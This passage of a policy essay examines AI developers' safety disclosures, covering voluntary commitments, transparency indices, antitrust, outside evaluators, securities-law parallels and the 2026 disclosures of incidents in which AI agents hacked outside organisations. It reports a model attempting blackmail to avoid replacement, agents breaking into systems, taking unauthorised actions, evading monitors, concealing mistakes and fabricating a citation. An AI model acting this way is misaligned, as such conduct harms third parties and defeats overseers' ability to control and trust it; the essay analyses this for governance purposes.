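Companies faced no penalty for breaking either set of promises. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported that the companies said they were working to keep their White House promises, while former employees and board members warned lawmakers. Computer Weekly covered an open letter from current and former employees, who wanted to remain free to raise concerns in public until companies had a proper anonymous procedure. At least one firm still had no published framework long after the Seoul deadline: the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, had none in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of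 Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### The missing reports of spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It called the release experimental and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It published a short model card on 16 April, three weeks after the public began using the model, and a longer technical report later. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that British lawmakers scrutinized the delay, pointing to Google's public commitments. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model that spring.

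Delaying the release until the model card was ready would have used up about a sixth of a four-month technical lead. Google did not cite competition as a reason, but by labelling the model "experimental" it could release first and report afterwards.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, also without a safety report. It said that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. This was a reasonable reading of the White House promise, and OpenAI did have more capable models. But less capable models can still behave badly. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, whereas OpenAI's o3 model did at least as well as Anthropic's own. Both companies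 had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, so the results may exaggerate what ordinary users would see. Still, customers got this information from a competitor four months after the release.

OpenAI changed its practice somewhat in May 2025, when it opened a web page of safety test results, including those for GPT-4.1. California and the European Union later turned some of the voluntary promises into legal duties. Companies still had a commercial motive to disclose little. "There is a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy," an interviewee told Tech Brew (2025), adding that this gave companies some incentive not to keep their documentation up to date.

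Anthropic took the opposite course that May. Its report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The finding attracted wide press coverage, including *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025). The first headlines were about Claude, but a month later Anthropic published further tests in which models from Google, OpenAI and other developers did much the same.

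This is close to a pure case of disclosing first, and the commercial damage seems to have been small. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about thirtyfold between early 2025 and mid-2026, though it might have grown even faster without the story. The test was also artificial, so customers had little reason to think the fault would affect them. A report that Claude was deleting customers' files would have been a harder test of whether a firm can disclose first without losing sales.

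### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some promises apply only while competitors keep similar safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to relax these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

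The last condition still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above those of a careless rival. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a competitor released a similar model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the condition. If other developers adopted the same rule, the least careful firm at the frontier would influence the safeguards of all of them. The requirement that overall risk must not rise would limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met.

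Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, some citing "competitor-contingent conditions". The institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to restore its original promise.

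A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the careful one loses customers and influence and the public may be no safer. But the new condition will seldom require a pause, because leads in this market are short. If a developer is two months ahead and needs four months to fix a fault, pausing would put it two months behind. The old promise would have applied even when competitors were close, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

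Both companies' conditions also require them to know what their rivals are doing. If a competitor has published no report, OpenAI cannot judge whether that competitor's safeguards are comparable to its own. It might then wrongly assume they are weak and relax its own. Requiring timely reports would prevent that mistake, but it could also let a firm confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak, which would give it a reason to weaken its own.

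In 2026 the leading companies began to speak more favourably about slowing down, but none offered to do so alone. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. Each would support a pause only if several well-funded developers, in both the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify.

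### How much each firm discloses

Two indices compare the companies. In one, Wan and colleagues score 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a model's training, properties and use. Seven companies submitted information, and the researchers compiled the rest from public sources. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that of the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18. xAI, scored for the first time, got 14.

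These falls exaggerate how much less companies disclosed, because the researchers also made the test harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. The drop in participation is better evidence that companies had become less willing to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies approached agreed to submit reports, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic was among the companies that stopped submitting them.

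The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its "information sharing" grade measures more than disclosure because it partly reflects whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence.

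| Company | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Overall safety grade, summer 2026 | Information-sharing grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | C | B− |
| Google / Google DeepMind | −6 | C | B− |
| Meta | −29 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Not scored in 2024 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not scored in 2024 | F | D− |
| Mistral | −37 | F | D− |

Companies in the middle of the transparency index have not kept disclosing more, as they would if unravelling were at work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in that range. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

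The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and none of them leads at the frontier. Perhaps business customers insist on documentation, or perhaps these firms have fewer secrets that a rival would want. Amazon also aims its models at businesses but scored far lower, which slightly favours the second explanation. But Mistral is behind the leaders too and still scored low, so being behind is not enough to make a company open.

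### Why firms do not simply agree to disclose together

In the two-firm game, both companies do better if both disclose. They could in principle sign a contract to disclose, but competition law makes them cautious. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn the most obvious kinds, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

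Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, identifies a joint pause as the hardest kind of collaboration to defend under antitrust law. If several developers agree to stop work whenever one of their models fails a safety test, they limit output, as cartels do. Sharing incident reports or testing methods is easier to defend, and Felstead thinks it would probably survive a legal challenge, though legal uncertainty can still deter it. US regulators added to that uncertainty in December 2024, when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that the uncertainty may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones.

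Congress could remove much of the doubt by extending existing laws. One statute guarantees qualifying joint research rule-of-reason treatment and limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple that amount. However, it excludes agreements that limit output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses. Another statute already exempts companies that share information about cyber threats. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan before they begin.

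Antitrust law has not stopped the largest developers from sharing some information privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange safety information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security.

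This arrangement reduces the disadvantage of disclosing first, because customers and legislators do not see the disclosure and rivals promise not to use it to build better products. That promise would be hard to enforce, since an engineer who has learned why a competitor's training method failed cannot forget it when designing the next model. xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the initial participants, and the public receives no reports.

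It is also hard to know how much the members share. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the exchange worked. The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to mandatory reporting, and that voluntary channels usually suit near misses better. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the risk that companies will share less is real.

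The agreement suggests that antitrust law is only part of the explanation. An agreement to publish safety reports would not obviously limit output, and should be easier to defend than a pause. Yet the largest developers have chosen to share their findings only with each other.

### Who decides what outside evaluators may publish

Readers of a voluntary safety report cannot normally verify that the developer has reported everything it knows, but an outside evaluator working inside the company, with access to its systems, might be able to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI responded within days that they should have "editorial independence".

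The private negotiations were more difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that its previous evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

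Both companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder to notice a fault that several developers share. Redaction has a similar drawback, because the details a rival most wants to read may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

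Even an evaluator with the right to publish may be reluctant to use it fully. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected what they decided to write and redact.

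Companies can refuse evaluators access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A company that accepted these terms while its rivals refused would risk being the only one with an embarrassing independent report.

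### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord that could have given the companies common terms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Independent evaluation was one of the accord's four measures, but Reuters notes that the text did not specify how evaluators should work.

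The White House later announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, after a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), each company promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each would announce how it planned to introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

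A common timetable helps with part of the problem because no company has to hire an auditor before its rivals do. In the two-firm game, however, a shared deadline changes behaviour only if the expected penalty for concealment is also large enough, and the accord has no legal penalty. None of the steps announced in December requires a company to publish a fault, so a firm could meet every deadline and still wait for its rivals to disclose first. The accord adds some compliance costs but does little to reduce the disadvantage of disclosing first.

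The government's other voluntary arrangement might even help established firms. Nolan (2026) reported in August on a framework for frontier AI that the administration had not published. Critics worried that officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. A developer that cannot read the rules may have to wait while one that already knows them prepares its next release.

The pledges on embedded evaluators go further than the accord because they include publication. They also show that competitors sometimes follow when one company goes first, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's public promise within days. But matching a promise is easy, and neither company had yet lost a customer or delayed a model because of an embedded evaluator's report. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before the two had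 settled what Faculty could examine or how it would report its findings.

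## The incident disclosures of 2026: who spoke first and what followed

In the summer of 2026, frontier AI firms had security incidents to disclose. Their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems, in several cases while the developers were testing how well the models could hack. The disclosures that followed are the best evidence so far on how much a firm loses by disclosing first.

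### The incidents and the delays

The best-documented attack was on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a chronology, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by three Claude models. The table lists these with the year's other main cases. A dash marks missing information.

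| Developer and outside system | Event | Developer learned | Told those affected | Public learned | Who disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: live internet, during a British government test | – | – | – | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
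| Meta | – | – | – | 5 August | – |
| OpenAI: a disused German wiki | – | – | – | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic: one further organisation | January | August | – | September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | – | – | September | Transluce, an evaluation firm |
| OpenAI: US government websites | – | – | – | September | Transluce and OpenAI |
| Google | – | – | – | September | A press report |
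| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | – | – | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |

Four of these cases have enough dates to show where the time went.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 7–9 days | 1 day | 1 day |
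| Anthropic: three organisations | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic: one further organisation | 6–8 months | – | Under 2 months |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 2–3 months | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks |

In July both companies published within a week of establishing what had happened. Most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew anything was wrong. A legal deadline that starts when a firm discovers an incident would have made little difference to either disclosure, and it would give firms no reason to look for incidents sooner.

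Developers cannot rely on victims to notice intrusions. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs. One of Anthropic's agents had taken login details and opened a database containing several hundred rows of one company's live data. The public would probably never have heard about it if Anthropic had not searched 141,006 records of old tests.

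A company can also miss incidents when it searches its own records. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic overlooked a batch of records in its first review and found it in August while compiling material for METR's investigation. That batch contained the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The date when OpenAI discovered its problem is also debatable. In late May, about eight weeks before the company's public disclosure, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the wider pattern of agents communicating with each other. The team's observation came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was arguably a near miss. A duty to report near misses might have brought it to the right people in time, but only if the team had recognised it as one.

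The October cases were stranger and less damaging. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report it.

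### Whether one disclosure led to others

In the theory of unravelling, a firm discloses because buyers would otherwise assume the worst. Anthropic's July disclosure partly fits this theory. The company began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and published the results a week later. It said OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review, commended OpenAI for publishing, and encouraged other developers to examine their own tests.

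But Anthropic's account mentions no pressure from customers, and the main effect of OpenAI's disclosure was to show Anthropic where to look. Until 23 July Anthropic was like the uninformed firms in Dye's model, which stay silent because they have no results to report. OpenAI's announcement turned it into an informed firm with bad news. This spillover was useful because three organisations had been broken into without Anthropic knowing.

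Once Anthropic knew, it could have kept quiet, as informed firms with bad results do in that model. Keeping quiet would have been difficult, because Anthropic needed to warn the victims and its testing partner, Irregular, and any of them might have talked. Anthropic was also the second company to disclose, after OpenAI. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* cites Jake Moore, a security specialist at ESET, who thought the publicity around OpenAI had made it easier for Anthropic to admit its own failures.

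Disclosing second also let Anthropic choose how to compare its incidents with OpenAI's. Its post lists several differences, including that its own review had found the incidents and that its newest model stopped once it identified the target as real. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, found it suspicious that Anthropic had revealed a three-month-old incident only then. Anthropic says it had only just found out. This explanation relies on the company's own dates, although it said it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts.

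If firms had been starting to disclose incidents voluntarily, other cases should have come out without outside help, but many did not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute was running the test, so it was a natural source for the report. Google's case came out after a press report.

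The wiki incident is harder to reconcile with unravelling. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a website for German software developers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. This was more than six weeks after its announcement about Hugging Face, so even the company that spoke first had not disclosed everything.

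CNA reported in November that developers had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Many more remain unpublished. Mother Jones, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and safeguards, though most had caused no known harm. Without knowing how many incidents a typical developer has, outsiders can't tell whether one that discloses few or none is careful, lucky or hiding something.

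One disclosure quickly prompted another from OpenAI's closest rival. After that, much of what the public learned depended on people outside the companies.

### What followed for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier without naming a culprit, and was presumably trying to find one. Staying silent was therefore riskier for OpenAI than it would have been for a firm whose victims had noticed nothing.

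State investigations still followed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September, then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general led a coalition from 15 states that sought information about the same attack (CNA, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

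In mid-November California went further and sued OpenAI. The state accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

All of these actions were against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was also examining Anthropic, but as part of an industry-wide inquiry. Anthropic had disclosed only nine days after OpenAI, so OpenAI appears to have been treated more harshly for disclosing first, though there are several other explanations.

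One difference between the incidents was their severity. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials from them across four regions. Anthropic's agents used basic techniques against organisations that the company did not name, and the most serious case involved a single database. An attorney general choosing between the two companies would probably have started with OpenAI, regardless of which had disclosed first.

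A coalition of state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI for documents about its activities, as Moon (2026) reported in June in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*. So some of the later scrutiny might have come without the Hugging Face attack.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the subpoena to the July disclosure alone. Bonta served it about ten weeks after that disclosure but only days after OpenAI said that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents at the company. By September OpenAI had disclosed one incident promptly and had admitted to keeping quiet about another. The subpoena could be a response to the prompt disclosure, the silence, or the growing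 number of incidents.

Disclosure may still have made the legal cases easier to bring. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as people trying to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's admission about what its team had seen in late May is evidence of this kind. The legal risk does not depend much on being first, because a company that reports at the same time as its rivals also creates evidence against itself. A common deadline would therefore not reduce this risk, though a safe harbour could.

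Both companies also lost working time. OpenAI quarantined the model chiefly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and testing. These losses came mostly from finding the fault rather than disclosing it. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, a week before it told the public. A careful firm that kept its findings secret would have had to stop its tests too, but a firm that never looked for faults would have lost no time.

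### Customers, investors and the press

There is little sign that customers punished either company. Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown coincided with its first two disclosures, but unpopular models and seasonal demand may explain it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi also cites a data retention problem with the Claude Fable model. If safety disclosures had caused the slowdown, customers should also have moved away from OpenAI, whose incident was worse, but they used its Codex tool far more.

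Disclosure may still have done harm. OpenAI released a strong new model in September, which could have hidden a loss of trust, and large companies may take months to change supplier. The incidents also gave customers little reason to fear for themselves, because they happened during tests in which the developers had deliberately removed safeguards, and the victims were mostly third parties. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had not affected its customers' data or its products. Buyers may react differently to an agent that damages the business using it.

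Investors had more reason to worry, because an incident can delay the next model. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether the companies could keep growing (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). The newspaper also reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public, but that Altman later signalled it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* says that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

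Anthropic continued with its own listing, and in September it was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its value in its previous private funding round. OpenAI therefore lost the chance to list before its main rival, which could matter if investors have limited money for AI shares. But Altman's reason for the delay was the danger itself, and nothing suggests that OpenAI could have kept its original schedule by saying less about Hugging Face.

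Press coverage was critical of both companies. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow News that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". After Anthropic's disclosure, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told the Los Angeles Times that competition had led companies to cut corners on their test environments, and described Anthropic's containment as comically bad. Anthropic drew this criticism even though it disclosed second, but the article's headline, *Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms*, presented its case as one more in a series, which may have made it look less exceptional.

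Late disclosure brought criticism of its own. OpenAI had to explain its silence about the wiki as well as its agents' behaviour, and the Philadelphia police complained about Anthropic's delay at least as much as about the false tip. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of speaking early, because the table includes only incidents that eventually became public. It omits any break-in that a developer successfully kept hidden.

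Other news that autumn could also have influenced customers or politicians. Within about three weeks in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and Amodei called for a slowdown. With two main companies and so many overlapping events, the harm from disclosing first cannot be quantified. The evidence does suggest that companies lost few customers by disclosing failures that hurt outsiders. The legal consequences for OpenAI were considerable, but many of them may have come from the incidents themselves rather than from disclosure.

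### Political backlash and political gain

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors it might face "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its public positions on safety. The company said regulators might take enforcement action against it that they would not take against rivals in a similar position. It also said it might be treated worse in government contracting and in visa decisions for its staff. It still expects to keep speaking out and backing political groups.

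This resembles the harm from disclosing first, but in the filing Anthropic attributes the risk more to its advocacy and values than to its incident reports. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the most concrete example, the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

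According to the filing, the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts. It is evidence that the government will single out an AI company that displeases it. But the dispute began months before the July disclosures, so it doesn't show that reporting an incident provokes the same response.

Warnings to investors also need some discounting, because companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. A risk's appearance in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how likely it is. Anthropic does seem to have gone further than it needed to. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that an early version of the filing gave about 80 of its 261 main pages (31 per cent) to risks, compared with 38 of 277 (14 per cent) for SpaceX, though SpaceX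 also has a rocket business with more familiar risks. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, but that it believed the market would reward safe systems.

Others think that AI companies already benefit from talking about danger. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) cites analysts and former officials who believed the companies were seeking public favour and a say in their own oversight, shortly before the midterm elections and their planned share sales. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that the leaders were building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers, which would make it harder for smaller competitors to grow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, argued that the talk served to defuse political pressure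 for real action.

The companies rejected this reading. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models. The pause was expensive, which makes publicity a less likely motive. Rolfes's argument is plausible for the general warnings in Amodei's and Altman's essays and speeches, but less so for admissions of specific failures. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk drew attention away from existing dangers. The AP's list of subjects that the companies would find less comfortable includes uncontrolled hacking incidents. A company can gain influence by warning about AI in general and still have good reason not to disclose recent incidents involving its own agents.

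### OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework

The wiki incident led OpenAI to make its reporting more systematic. Days after the researchers' findings appeared, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI distinguished these incidents from its models' general tendencies, which safety reports already describe.

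On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against what people intended. It also disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. Scripps News reports that models had concealed mistakes, made up a citation, sought credentials without permission, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

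The framework covers behaviour that harmed nobody outside the company, so it could reveal near misses as well as incidents. However, it is voluntary, and OpenAI noted that the industry had no common standard for disclosure. The company therefore decides which events qualify, how serious they are and when it knows enough to publish, and nobody outside can penalise it for leaving something out.

The disclosure about US government websites on 25 September shows how much can depend on those judgements. OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several sites, including some belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to Mother Jones, the company did not regard any of these actions as breaches. The Associated Press called them hacks and credited Transluce with revealing them, while CBS News said the news followed a review of the models'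 behaviour. If a rule had covered only breaches, OpenAI could have stayed silent on the basis of its own classification.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the six published incidents were the worst, the most typical or the least embarrassing. To judge that, they would need to know how many incidents there were in total and why the rest were left out. The tens of thousands reportedly under review at OpenAI and Anthropic probably include many trivial ones, and publishing them all would bury the important cases.

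In the two-firm game, a voluntary framework leaves the legal penalty for concealment at zero, but it may create a modest reputational one, since a company that has promised to report looks worse when somebody else finds the incident. That penalty matters more as groups such as Transluce and the Nightingale Collective get better at finding incidents. OpenAI's promise binds only OpenAI, so if it keeps that promise while its rivals stay silent, it will publish a longer list of failures than they do, even if its models behave no worse. The White House's October demand for immediate disclosure of incidents at least applied to all developers.

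## Securities disclosure: who gained, who paid and who left

The incidents of 2026 involved too few companies to measure the disadvantage of disclosing first. Financial reporting offers far more data. Since 1934 US law has required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish regular accounts, and lawmakers have extended that duty to new groups of firms several times. Each extension lets researchers compare firms that had to start reporting with firms that already did.

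Most of these studies measure abnormal returns or liquidity. An abnormal return is the part of a change in share price that the movement of similar shares does not explain, so it estimates how much investors think an event has changed a company's value. Liquidity is how quickly investors can buy or sell a share without moving its price. It tends to improve when traders worry less that the people they trade with know something they don't.

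The original law is hard to judge by either measure because it covered every exchange-listed company at once, during the Great Depression, which left no good comparison group. The later extensions are better tests.

### The 1964 rule for over-the-counter shares

Over-the-counter (OTC) shares trade through dealers instead of on an exchange. In 1964 Congress extended the reporting duty to the larger OTC companies, several hundred in all. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares the companies most affected with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation. The listed companies had already been reporting for decades and gained no new duty.

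Shares in the firms that began reporting under the law rose by between 11.5 and 22 per cent more than expected between its proposal and its entry into force, according to the summary in Guttentag (2015), *The Unexpected Benefits of Mandatory Disclosure*. The shares also returned about 3.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the firms had begun to comply.

If reporting made these companies more valuable, it is odd that they had not already done it voluntarily. Perhaps a company cannot convince investors that it will keep reporting when the news is bad unless the law requires it to. AI developers have weakened their voluntary commitments since 2025, which suggests that investors would be right to doubt such promises. Greenstone and colleagues favour a different explanation, that public accounts made managers work harder for shareholders. The companies' operating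 performance did improve relative to the comparison group. But some of the outside shareholders' gain may have come at the expense of controlling insiders, and that part would not have made the companies more valuable overall.

The main weakness of the estimate is that the largest returns accumulated over a long period. If a slightly unsuitable comparison group skewed the estimate by half a percentage point a month, the error would reach about 9 points after a year and a half. However, the same method showed no abnormal returns once the law was in force, which is evidence against a constant error of this kind.

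Battalio and colleagues challenged the result in 2011 with a different test. When an OTC company announced that it would move to the New York Stock Exchange, its share price usually rose, partly because it would have to disclose more. After 1964, such companies already had to disclose more, so the rise should have been smaller, but they found no significant difference. They also found that, before the law, the dealers' association had required most OTC companies to send certified accounts to shareholders every year. The law may therefore have added less new information than it appears to have, although stricter enforcement could still have mattered to investors.

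### The bulletin board rule of 1999

The 1964 law left out smaller companies. Many of them traded on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system where dealers posted prices, without having to file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under a rule approved in 1999, every company on the board had to file current reports with the SEC or with a banking or insurance regulator. The SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) explains that the rule took effect in stages until June 2000, and that dealers could still quote removed companies elsewhere, for example in the Pink Sheets, a less regulated market. A notice from the dealers' association, now published by its successor FINRA, shows that the SEC granted dealers an exemption to make this easier. Companies could therefore realistically choose to leave the board instead of reporting.

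Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, studied the companies' choices and how their shares performed. The counts and the 3.4 per cent figure below come from Guttentag's summary.

| Group of companies | Number | Effect on share value | Effect on liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already filing | 1,360 | Rose 3.4% | Improved |
| Began filing because of the rule | 826 | Fell around the rule change | Improved |
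| Left the board | About 2,600 | Fell | Worsened |

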